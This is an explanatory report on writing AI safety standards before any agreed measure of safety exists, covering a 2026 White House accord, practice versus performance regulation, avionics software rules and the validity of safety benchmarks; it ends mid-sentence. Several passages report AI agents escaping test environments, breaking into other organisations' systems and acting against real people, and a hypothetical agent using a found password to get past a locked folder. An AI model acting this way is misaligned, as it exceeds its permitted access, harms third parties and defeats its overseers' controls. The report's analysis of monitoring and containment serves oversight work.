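# Setting AI safety standards before there is an agreed way to measure safety

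## What a safety standard is and why AI lacks an agreed measure

A safety standard is a written set of requirements against which someone can check a product, a process or an organisation. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), a two-page agreement on how the companies will keep their most capable AI systems safe. The accord has most of the parts of a safety standard, including duties, people to carry them out, an outside checker and, since December, dates, but it has no measurement that would show whether a company has met it. Anyone who writes or enforces an AI safety standard today has the same problem, because researchers, companies and governments have not agreed which measurements would show that a developer built a system safely.

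### The accord and its dates

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. (The government's December statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.) They committed to four layers of controls and audits for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the layers almost in full:

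1. The company runs internal safety controls, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent or detect harm. With them it monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
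2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that repairs happen.

The clause about hacking follows recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from what were supposed to be test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

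The accord has no legal force. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Zuckerberg called it a start. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

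The government's side of the work began on 15 October, when the administration's AI task force adopted its charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This started a 120-day window for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that two officials run a working group on the accord itself and that no new laws or rules came up at the first meeting.

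Dates came on 3 December, when members of the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with a timetable, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
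| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members, as a committee, to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

An auditor who takes the job on 31 December will find no instructions on what to measure. Under the accord, the auditor's task is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". In the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it is "to monitor model safety". Neither phrase specifies what to observe, how to score it or what score is good enough. Stan wrote on 6 December that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing.

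Who may act as auditor is equally unsettled. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but anyone can check her point against the commitment's wording.

The deadlines also fall in an awkward order. The task force's 120 days, counted from 15 October, end on 12 February 2027, which is the government's deadline for deciding its position. The companies' minimum standards are due twelve days earlier, so the companies will have to write them with whatever measures they have.

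### The parts of a standard, with a car

Suppose a government wants cars to be safe in traffic. Safety in traffic is a construct, a property that people want to know about but cannot observe directly. The government's engineers therefore measure a proxy, something observable that stands in for the construct. Here they choose the distance a car needs to stop. To turn stopping distance into a figure, they need a metric, a defined procedure that converts observations into a number or grade. For example, they could load the car to its legal weight, brake hard from 100 km/h on a dry, level track, measure the distance to standstill, and average the results of six runs.

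The rule needs two more numbers. The first is the coverage threshold, the value above which something falls under the standard. Here it is 25 km/h, so the rule applies to every vehicle that can go faster than that, which leaves out golf carts and mobility scooters. The second is the pass mark, which a covered vehicle meets by stopping within 70 metres. Being able to go 26 km/h brings a car under the rule but doesn't make it fail. The coverage threshold and the pass mark are easy to confuse in debates about AI, where people use the word "threshold" for both.

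A metric can have low reliability or low validity. A stopping-distance test has low reliability if repeating it gives different results, for example if six runs with the same car range from 55 to 80 metres. It has low validity if the results do not support the conclusion people want to draw from them, for example if the runs agree to within a metre but cars with short stopping distances injure as many people as other cars. Repeating the test reveals low reliability, but low validity can go unnoticed for years because every car gets a consistent number.

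Engineers can check whether a car's stopping distance is related to injuries, because crashes are common enough for statisticians to compare the two. Cars also do more or less one job, their brakes work much the same way a few months after leaving the factory, and hardly anyone disputes what a crash is.

### Why AI has no such measure

None of that holds for frontier AI. The worst harms are rare, and some have never happened, so a tester can run many trials, see nothing, and still not know whether the danger is there. The models are also general-purpose. The same model may write software and answer medical questions, and what it can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Nobody can list the conditions of use in advance, so testers have no counterpart to the dry, level track.

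Rapid change makes safety even harder to measure. A developer may test a model with less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its customers will give it a few months later, and the score then no longer describes the system in use. People also disagree about what counts as safe, a question engineers don't have to settle before they test brakes. Some people consider a model safe if it will not help build a weapon, while others would add that it must not discriminate, invade privacy or mislead.

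Ziosi, Plueckebaum and 27 colleagues (2026) give the fullest survey of these difficulties in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in February. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, as existing international standards describe the stages, and listed the questions that remain open. They report a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus", which they attribute to the pace of technological change. They add that the main international standards for managing AI risk date largely from before general-purpose models and address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task.

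The reviewers also gave every open problem one of three labels: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a poor fit between frontier AI and established risk management, or a failure to do well what people already agree should be done. They list fifteen problems in the first two stages, where an organisation plans its risk management and identifies its risks. Eight are cases of poor fit, six are failures of implementation, and only one is a lack of consensus, over how to judge whether safety controls work when so few of them have a record of sustained use. The accord's auditors must answer that question with whatever methods they can find.

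AI lacks an agreed measure of safety in large part because it has not adopted methods that other industries already have. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Both industries express risk directly, as the likelihood of a harm of known severity.

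AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a company's own policy requires further safeguards. The reviewers think these thresholds are a weak proxy for risk. If a model can help an amateur attack a power grid, harm is possible, but its likelihood also depends on who has access to the model, who wants to attack a grid, and how well the grid's operators have defended it.

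Companies also judge risk by comparison, usually by estimating marginal risk, the extra risk relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers used different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. European transport regulators also use comparison, and require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. If the baseline moves, small permitted increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose a company may release any model that adds no more than 5 per cent to the risk of the model before it. After ten releases that each meet this limit, the permitted risk has grown by 63 per cent, since 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63.

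The review is limited as evidence because it infers the lack of consensus from the literature, not from a poll of experts. It also describes its list as illustrative and states that not every author endorses every part. Readers can still check its central observation for themselves: aviation regulators can cite a number, while AI companies mostly cite different kinds of things when they give their criteria for acceptable risk.

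### Acting before the evidence is in

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the choice of whether to set standards without an agreed measure of safety as an evidence dilemma. A government that responds too early may entrench ineffective policy, and one that delays may leave society exposed to serious risks.

The best argument for waiting is that a bad measure is hard to remove. Once a metric is in a standard, companies hire people to produce it, auditors build a business on checking it, and every firm that passes has a reason to defend it. A certificate based on a bad measure also does harm, because a hospital that would probably ask hard questions about an uncertified system may ask none about a certified one. AI changes fast enough that a standard could soon be outdated but still in force. Duball writes that House Speaker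 Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had helped make obsolete the AI principles and legislative solutions in a report by the House's own task force. If Congress had written them into law, companies would now be complying with them.

But waiting helps only if evidence becomes available in the meantime, and there is little reason to expect developers to share it unless they are prompted. They hold most of it, including test results, usage logs and records of near misses. When an agent breaks into someone else's database, the company chooses when to tell outsiders. While governments wait, each company also picks its own way to measure safety, and these choices become hard to change, just as a premature law would. People outside the companies bear the risk throughout, and the intrusions of 2026 have already affected some of them.

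California has tried to escape the dilemma with a law, SB 53, that New York and Illinois have since used as a model. Under the law, frontier developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. Ziosi presents this approach as a way to generate evidence for better policy later.

The lack of evidence seems a strong reason to start setting standards, and the risk of entrenchment seems a reason to be careful about which requirements to adopt first. If a duty to keep logs and report incidents is badly drafted, a legislature can amend it without much difficulty, whereas a numerical pass mark with a certificate attached is much harder to withdraw. But record-keeping still requires some agreement on what to measure. If one company counts every blocked login attempt as an incident and another counts only successful break-ins, the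 government cannot combine their figures.

### A developer with a million tasks a month

A hypothetical developer has customers who use AI agents to reconcile invoices, book travel and repair code. These agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision, and they perform one million tasks a month. The developer must show that the agents do not gain unauthorised access to outside systems, which is close to what the accord's signatories promised.

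That sentence only names a construct, the property to be measured. The safety team could give an auditor a list of its controls with proof that each one runs, the agents' score on a staged test with tempting, badly protected computers, or the number of alerts from last month's million tasks. All three are proxies for the same property, and they can give conflicting results. For example, every control may be running in a month when the alerts double.

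The accord's wording does not settle the choice. Suppose the developer built a monitor to catch agents that use stolen passwords, and an agent copies a company database that has no password. The monitor raises no alert, as its designers intended, so an auditor who checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" can truthfully report that this one is.

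## Choosing between required practices and required results

A practice requirement covers what a developer must do, such as running a monitor, whatever the result. A performance requirement covers what result a system must achieve, such as not entering outside systems without permission, however the developer builds it. In the month when its agent copied the database, the developer would have passed under the monitoring rule. It would have failed under the rule about entry, provided that someone noticed. The writer of a standard must choose between the two kinds of requirement before picking a metric, because the choice determines what there is to measure.

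### When each kind of rule can work

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide practice requirements further, according to whether the government steps in when a firm plans its work or when it carries the work out. With performance requirements added, this gives a regulator three options. For AI agents they might look like this:

- Prescribe a technique: "Send all of an agent's network traffic through a gateway that logs it."
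- Require a management process: "Work out how your agents could get into outside systems, write a plan for each way, and keep records of what you did."
- Require a result: "Your agents may cause no more than a stated number of intrusions per million tasks."

A prescribed technique is easy to check, but it may cost too much at one firm and do too little at another, and it removes the incentive to look for something better. Requiring a result leaves firms free to find the cheapest method, but the government has to be able to measure the result. Requiring a management process leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risks, but they also have an interest in keeping costs down.

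Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice between requiring practices and requiring results depends on whether the government can measure the results at reasonable cost and whether the firms are alike.

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ, or their technology keeps changing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government can measure the result cheaply | Prescribe a technique or require a result | Require a result |
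| Government cannot measure the result cheaply | Prescribe a technique | Require a management process |

A regulator can measure a result through a proxy if the proxy tracks the result closely. For instance, it can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel the station burns, without a detector in the chimney.

Frontier AI seems to belong in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. Prescribing practices requires technology that is stable over time as well as firms that are alike. A handful of companies train broadly similar models, but a containment technique that a regulator prescribes this winter may not suit next summer's agents. A type of rule can also meet the table's conditions for being workable and still fail. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public goal unless regulators can get them to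 take that goal seriously in their planning.

The meat-processing case shows how a regulator can combine required practices with required results. US inspectors traditionally judged carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff", which cannot detect microbes. Laboratory tests can, but they cover a limited number of samples, and some meat has to ship before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required plants to adopt a management process called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant draws a flow chart of its production and identifies the hazards at each stage. It then finds the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets its own limit for each point, decides how often to check it, and writes down what staff will do when a reading crosses the limit. The department also set performance requirements for levels of E. coli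 and Salmonella in sampled meat.

In *Supreme Beef Processors v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the department had exceeded its authority in setting the Salmonella requirement, because the test partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A required result for AI agents could lead to the same dispute. If a customer gives an agent a stolen password and the agent uses it to enter a system, the intrusion counts against the developer, who may have had no way to know the password was stolen.

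Coglianese and Lazer add in a footnote that a regulator can apply their analysis separately to each part of a problem. This matters for AI because "safety" as a whole may be impossible to measure even when some of its parts are easy to measure. A standard can treat the measurable parts differently from the rest.

### How aviation handles software nobody can test enough

Aviation has the numerical risk targets that AI lacks, but for software it relies on required practices. Aviation regulators use guidance called DO-178C when they approve the software on board an aircraft. Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (Mobility Engineering, 2017) explains that the worse the possible failure, the more assurance the developer must provide. The severity of the failure determines which of five levels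 the software is assigned, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. The objectives cover all of development, from writing requirements through design and coding to verification.

Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* and Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?*, both from companies that sell to avionics developers, give the same totals:

| Level | What a failure could do | Objectives |
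| --- | --- | --- |
| A, catastrophic | Cause deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B, hazardous | Seriously reduce safety or the crew's ability to fly, with serious or fatal injuries | 69 |
| C, major | Significantly cut the safety margin or add to the crew's workload, with discomfort or minor injuries | 62 |
| D, minor | Slightly reduce the safety margin or add to the crew's workload | 26 |
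| E, no effect | Nothing that affects safety | 0 |

Rapita Systems also lists a maximum failure rate per flight-hour for the upper levels: one in a billion for level A, one in ten million for level B and one in 100,000 for level C. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no developer can demonstrate the level A rate by testing before the aircraft enters service. The developer meets the 71 objectives instead.

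The testing objectives become more demanding from level C to level A. Suppose the software sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once, including the one that sounds the warning. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of the decision, warning and no warning. At level A, they must also show that each condition affects the outcome by itself, so testers need one case where changing only the height changes the outcome and another where changing only the wheel position does.

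Some objectives also require independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item. Rapita Systems counts 33 such objectives at level A and 8 at level C, while Wind River counts 30 and 5. On either count, moving from level C to level A adds nine objectives but 25 independent checks. Much of the extra assurance for the most dangerous software therefore comes from a second person checking work that level C already requires.

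Meeting the 71 objectives does not show that the probability of failure is one in a billion. Regulators accept the objectives as a substitute because engineers judge that software built this way rarely fails, and they can compare that judgement with decades of flights.

An AI standard could borrow the avionics practice of grading software by the severity of a possible failure more easily than it could borrow the avionics objectives. To meet those objectives, developers write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. A developer of AI agents can write the requirement "do not use a password you happen to find", but can't trace it to any line of code in the model. Grading is also harder for a general-purpose model, because the same agent may book a hotel and later change the settings of a water pump.

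### What the AI standards and guidelines require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, is a management-process standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it. It must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to deal with those risks, and assess how the systems could affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself, correct what went wrong, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists controls to consider, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

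The standard sets no limit on harm. Each organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one certified developer could tolerate one intrusion a year while another tolerates one a week. An auditor can confirm that both have criteria and apply them.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to have a quality management system. The European Commission considers that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match this requirement, so it requested a new standard, which became EN 18286:2026. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the new standard on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal.

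That publication made EN 18286 a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance once the Official Journal cites it. The burden of proof moves to the authorities, who must show that a provider does not comply. The presumption extends only to the legal duties that the standard covers. For EN 18286 those are the Act's duties on quality management. They require a provider to have written procedures for:

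- complying with the law and controlling changes to the system
- designing the system and checking the design
- testing it before, during and after development
- managing data and risks
- monitoring the system once customers use it, and reporting serious incidents
- keeping records and assigning responsibility to managers and staff

A provider must state which tests it will run and how often, but a quality management system does not itself set the score that the AI system must reach. The Commission has requested separate standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects.

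Public bodies have also begun to recommend more specific practices for frontier developers. On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent. AISI sees a need for this work because AI progress has outpaced several existing practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge while a model is still in development. It hopes to work out best practice with developers rather than impose requirements, and the results could later inform formal technical standards.

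AISI had recently had to choose practices for its own laboratory. In August it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes that the institute promised to make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. AISI made the changes and resumed most testing around the start of October. Its conditions for resuming were practices; a required result would have been of little use, because a few weeks without an incident could not have shown that the changes worked.

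American agencies have published a fuller list. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute and two security agencies, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies add that the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The list runs from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. Some of the detailed advice prescribes techniques:

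- Give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task needs.
- Where possible, let it connect only to addresses on a strict list of permitted ones, through a monitored gateway.
- Where possible, run it on computing infrastructure that the organisation uses once and then discards.

Other advice describes management processes, such as writing a policy for responding to defined scenarios, agreeing how to score the severity of incidents, and holding drills. The agencies also tell organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit security weaknesses. But the headings of the ten practices contain no required result, so a developer could adopt all ten without committing to any particular rate of incidents.

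One reason to prefer required practices is political. A required result forces somebody to decide how much harm is acceptable, and in Britain nobody has. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, beginning with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee argues that the decision must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. A standard that requires only practices is easier to adopt because it lets everyone put off that decision, but developers then end up deciding how much risk is acceptable.

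### Following every step and still building something unsafe

The main objection to practice requirements is that a developer can meet them all and still release a dangerous system. This can happen in several ways, which leave different kinds of evidence.

A firm may treat planning as paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer expect some firms to spend as little as they can on analysis and to write plans that keep their own costs down. Regulators sometimes make this easy. A Massachusetts law requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they do not have to carry it out. Similarly, no law obliges the companies in the White House accord to follow the internal standards they adopt. An auditor can look for signs that a plan is only paperwork, such as identical wording for very different products or no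 changes after an incident.

Coglianese and Lazer think requiring a firm to plan may be enough when its interests largely coincide with the public's, because the firm then has reason to act on what it finds. Otherwise, the government has to require and check both the plan and its implementation. Developers of AI agents have an interest in preventing intrusions, which embarrass them and alarm their customers. That interest weakens when a safeguard slows the product down or when an intrusion would probably go unnoticed.

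A firm may also faithfully carry out a practice that does little good. Monitoring, which almost every proposed AI standard includes, could be one such practice. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". Some of the most useful techniques could also become less effective as AI develops. A standard may therefore require monitoring whose benefit nobody has measured, and that benefit may shrink while the rule stays the same. An incident that occurs while every control is working would be a sign of this problem.

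The most serious errors may come before the required steps begin. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered this software. The software did what its specification required, but Boeing had classed an unintended activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would respond correctly. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about the system, so this isn't a clear case of full compliance. But it shows that under any scheme that sets its demands by severity, a developer whose engineers underestimate the severity can meet the objectives for the wrong level.

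### Does compliance with a process reduce harm?

Evidence from other industries is mixed. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied about 31,000 US manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states with laws that required planning to prevent pollution. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did. This is encouraging because such laws mostly require a plan, not a result. However, the plants reported their own releases, and states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution.

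Surgical checklists show that a safety practice can be widely adopted without a clear improvement in results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to report whether they used such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared results before and after adoption at 101 of these hospitals. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

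Neither study had a randomised control group, so other changes in the hospitals could explain part of either result. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement. Still, the most likely lesson is that a practice can help where staff adopt it with training and attention, and that a record of compliance is poor evidence that they adopted it that way. An AI auditor who sees only the compliance record is in the same position as the Ontario government, but has no measure like death rates for checking whether the practice worked.

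Defenders of practice requirements can accept these criticisms and still object to performance requirements. If nobody can measure a result, a rule requiring it will either go unenforced or reward developers for not looking for problems. A company with poor monitoring will detect and report fewer intrusions than one with good monitoring, so it will look safer under a performance requirement. Regulators can also often enforce a performance requirement only after someone has been harmed, whereas an inspector can find a missing gateway on the first day.

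Coglianese and Lazer also argue that a duty to analyse hazards may lead firms to find improvements they are willing to make for their own benefit. Firms often do not study their risks because they doubt that the search will pay for itself, and the duty makes them pay for it anyway.

These replies justify some practices better than others. A duty to log every connection is useful even if logging prevents nothing, because without the log nobody could later check whether other safeguards work. A duty to have an "appropriate" policy offers no such benefit, and Coglianese and Lazer note that inspectors have trouble enforcing words like that without being arbitrary. Very detailed rules, on the other hand, remove the flexibility that made a management process attractive. Some regulators keep the binding rule general and put the detail in non-binding guidance, though firms may treat the guidance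 as binding.

### A procedure for choosing

The person writing the standard can make the choice separately for each way in which the harm could happen:

1. List the ways.
2. For each, ask whether someone other than the developer could observe the result cheaply, or observe a proxy that tracks it closely. If so, require the result.
3. If not, ask whether a known technique works across developers and is likely to keep working for the life of the rule. If so, prescribe it.
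4. If neither is possible, require a management process. Make the developer carry out its plan as well as write it, and specify the records that would show whether it did.
5. For every required practice, write down the evidence that it reduces harm. Where there is none, require the developer to collect some.

The developer with a million tasks a month starts with three ways in which an agent could gain unauthorised access.

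| What the agent does | Can an outsider observe it? | Is there a settled technique? | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connects to an address that its task does not need | Yes, if all traffic passes through a gateway that logs it | Yes, a list of permitted addresses | A result: no connection to an unlisted address gets through |
| Logs in with a password that nobody gave it for the task | Often not, because the login looks legitimate | Largely, by keeping other passwords and files out of its reach | A technique: access only to what the task needs |
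| Misuses a system that its task allows it to reach | Often not | No | A management process |

The required result in the first row depends on a prescribed technique, because without the gateway there is nothing to count. The developer also has to install the gateway, and the auditor has to check that no traffic bypasses it.

The database without a password could fall under either the first row or the last. If it sits at an address the task does not need, the gateway should block the connection, and a copy of the data in the agent's files means the developer has failed. If the agent was supposed to use another service at the same address, the gateway will let it through, and the management process has to cover the case. Before giving agents a new tool or a new model, the safety team must work out what the agents could reach with it, have people try to make them misuse that access, and rehearse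 shutting the agents down. The team must record what it found and what it changed.

The developer also reports every confirmed intrusion, however the intruder got in. For now, the standard sets no passing threshold for the total, because intrusions may have gone unnoticed in a month when none were reported.

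## Turning "safe" into something that can be observed

The developer has to report every confirmed intrusion, but nobody has defined an intrusion yet. Suppose an agent opened a database that had no password. Two people reading the same log could disagree about whether it broke in or read something the owner had left public. The writer of the standard has to settle cases like this before choosing a metric. Social scientists have long had the same difficulty with constructs such as democracy and ideology, and they have a procedure for handling it.

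### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this procedure to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Their main example is a test of how much an AI system's output demeans social groups. The steps are:

1. Collect the meanings that people attach to the word. At this stage "demeaning text" could concern any group and any kind of insult.
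2. Choose one explicit definition and connect it to things that people can observe. The designers might limit the test to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and look for patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They also state how the observations combine, here by adding up the occurrences.
3. Build the tools for observing, such as instructions for the people who label the text, and a scoring rule.
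4. Decide which outputs the result should describe, take a sample of them, and apply the tools.
5. Check whether the results support the intended conclusion. If they don't, revise the definition or the tools.

Demeaning text is the construct in this example, and the patterns are the proxies. The labelling instructions and the scoring rule make up the metric.

Wallach and colleagues want designers to finish the definition before they build the tools, so that more people can debate the definition. A disability campaigner can object if it doesn't cover calling disabled people "inspirational", but would struggle to find the same omission in a computer program.

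AI researchers often seem to start testing for something before they have defined it. Suppose they want to know how often a model repeats its training data, which matters in copyright disputes. They have to decide whether a match must be at least 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) long or at least 50, and whether a translation counts. If the definition doesn't cover these points, the programmer who writes the scoring script will decide them, probably without telling anyone.

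One objection is that existing tests more or less work and everybody uses them. Wallach and colleagues reply that "more or less" is no longer good enough now that so many people use these systems for real work. They concede that changing this practice will take a lot of effort.

### Content, construct and external validity

A measure can fail to support a conclusion in several ways. One is poor content validity, which means the measure leaves out important parts of the construct. If the patterns in the demeaning-text test leave out common slurs, a system that produces nothing but those slurs will get a perfect score. People who know the subject can often find such gaps by reading the definition, before anyone runs a test.

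A score has construct validity to the extent that it reflects the construct and not something else. Some researchers use the term more broadly, to cover every kind of validity discussed here. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks using mathematics benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The first check is for convergent validity. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The second is for discriminant validity, which means that the scores should distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities.

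Some mathematics benchmarks do poorly on the latter check. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a system's training data. That frequency should make no difference to a system that can reason, so the benchmarks were probably measuring memory as well as reasoning.

A test result has external validity if it holds outside the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

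External validity is a particular problem for general-purpose AI. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, points out that the same system may run on different data, in different workflows and with different amounts of human oversight. An auditor with good evidence that a measure is valid for invoice agents therefore needs new evidence before applying it to agents that repair code.

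There is no agreement on how much evidence a measure needs to count as valid enough. Wallach and colleagues suggest asking for more evidence when the stakes are higher, and publishing the definition, the tools and the validity checks with every result. A standard can require publishing these even while experts disagree about the measure.

### How existing benchmarks compare

Two large reviews show how often researchers follow these steps. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks. They searched preprints and papers from leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for the word "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). They kept papers in English that introduced a safety benchmark. They classified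 the benchmarks in batches until no new patterns appeared, which happened after 160, and added 50 more to make sure.

This is a good way to find out what kinds of flaws exist, but it is less good for estimating how common each one is, because a batch with no new kind of flaw can still change the percentages. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as "indicative trends".

The review by Bean and colleagues covers language-model benchmarks of every kind, and only 8 per cent of them are about alignment. They started with 46,114 articles from six conferences, narrowed these to 2,189 with keywords and then to 522 with a language model, and had 29 experts choose and assess the final 445. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

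Definitions are the first weak point. Yu and colleagues found that 79 of the 210 safety benchmarks (38 per cent) explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In the other review, 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, which leaves about 41 per cent of the articles with a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms, which makes it difficult to use in a standard.

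Borrowing a definition from a regulation lets an outsider compare a benchmark with a text that the benchmark's designers did not write. It doesn't make the benchmark valid, since the regulation may have had another purpose.

The safety benchmarks also concentrate on dangers researchers already know about. According to Yu and colleagues, 170 of them (81 per cent) test predefined risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts for getting round a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new examples of a known type of risk. Only seven test for problems familiar from other machine learning research or for behaviour nobody had anticipated.

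Most of the tests are also unlike real use. Some 143 benchmarks, or 68 per cent, rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. In one bias test, for instance, the model reads that a doctor has a slim patient and an obese patient, and must say which has had healthy habits recently. A real medical conversation would contain far more information about both patients.

Testing a single exchange can be enough when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon. Such tests are also inexpensive and easy to repeat, so it would be wrong to count all 143 benchmarks as failures. But intrusions by AI agents tend to develop over many steps. An agent may encounter a locked folder, search for another way in, find a password in an old file and use it. A test that ends after one answer can't detect any of these steps.

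The share of passes or failures is the only or main metric in 166 of the safety benchmarks. Just 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A pass-or-fail test would give the same failing score to an agent that read one misplaced file and an agent that shut down a hospital's server.

Researchers leave out the last step of the procedure, checking that the results support the conclusion, more often than any other. Bean and colleagues found that only 53 per cent of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

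### Repairing the benchmarks

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. To improve coverage, they ask designers to list the risks that a benchmark leaves out, search for new risks with open-ended methods, and treat familiar technical problems as safety problems. One such problem is a model's loss of accuracy on data unlike its training data. To improve scoring, they ask designers to account for how common each kind of request is, justify any severity scale, and report uncertainty.

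The remaining recommendations concern how the score relates to harm in the real world. Designers should define each harm and say whose values they used to judge it. They should record the exact versions of models, prompts and scoring rules, base the test on real use, and revise it with the people the harm affects.

The recommendation about how common requests are comes with a formula:

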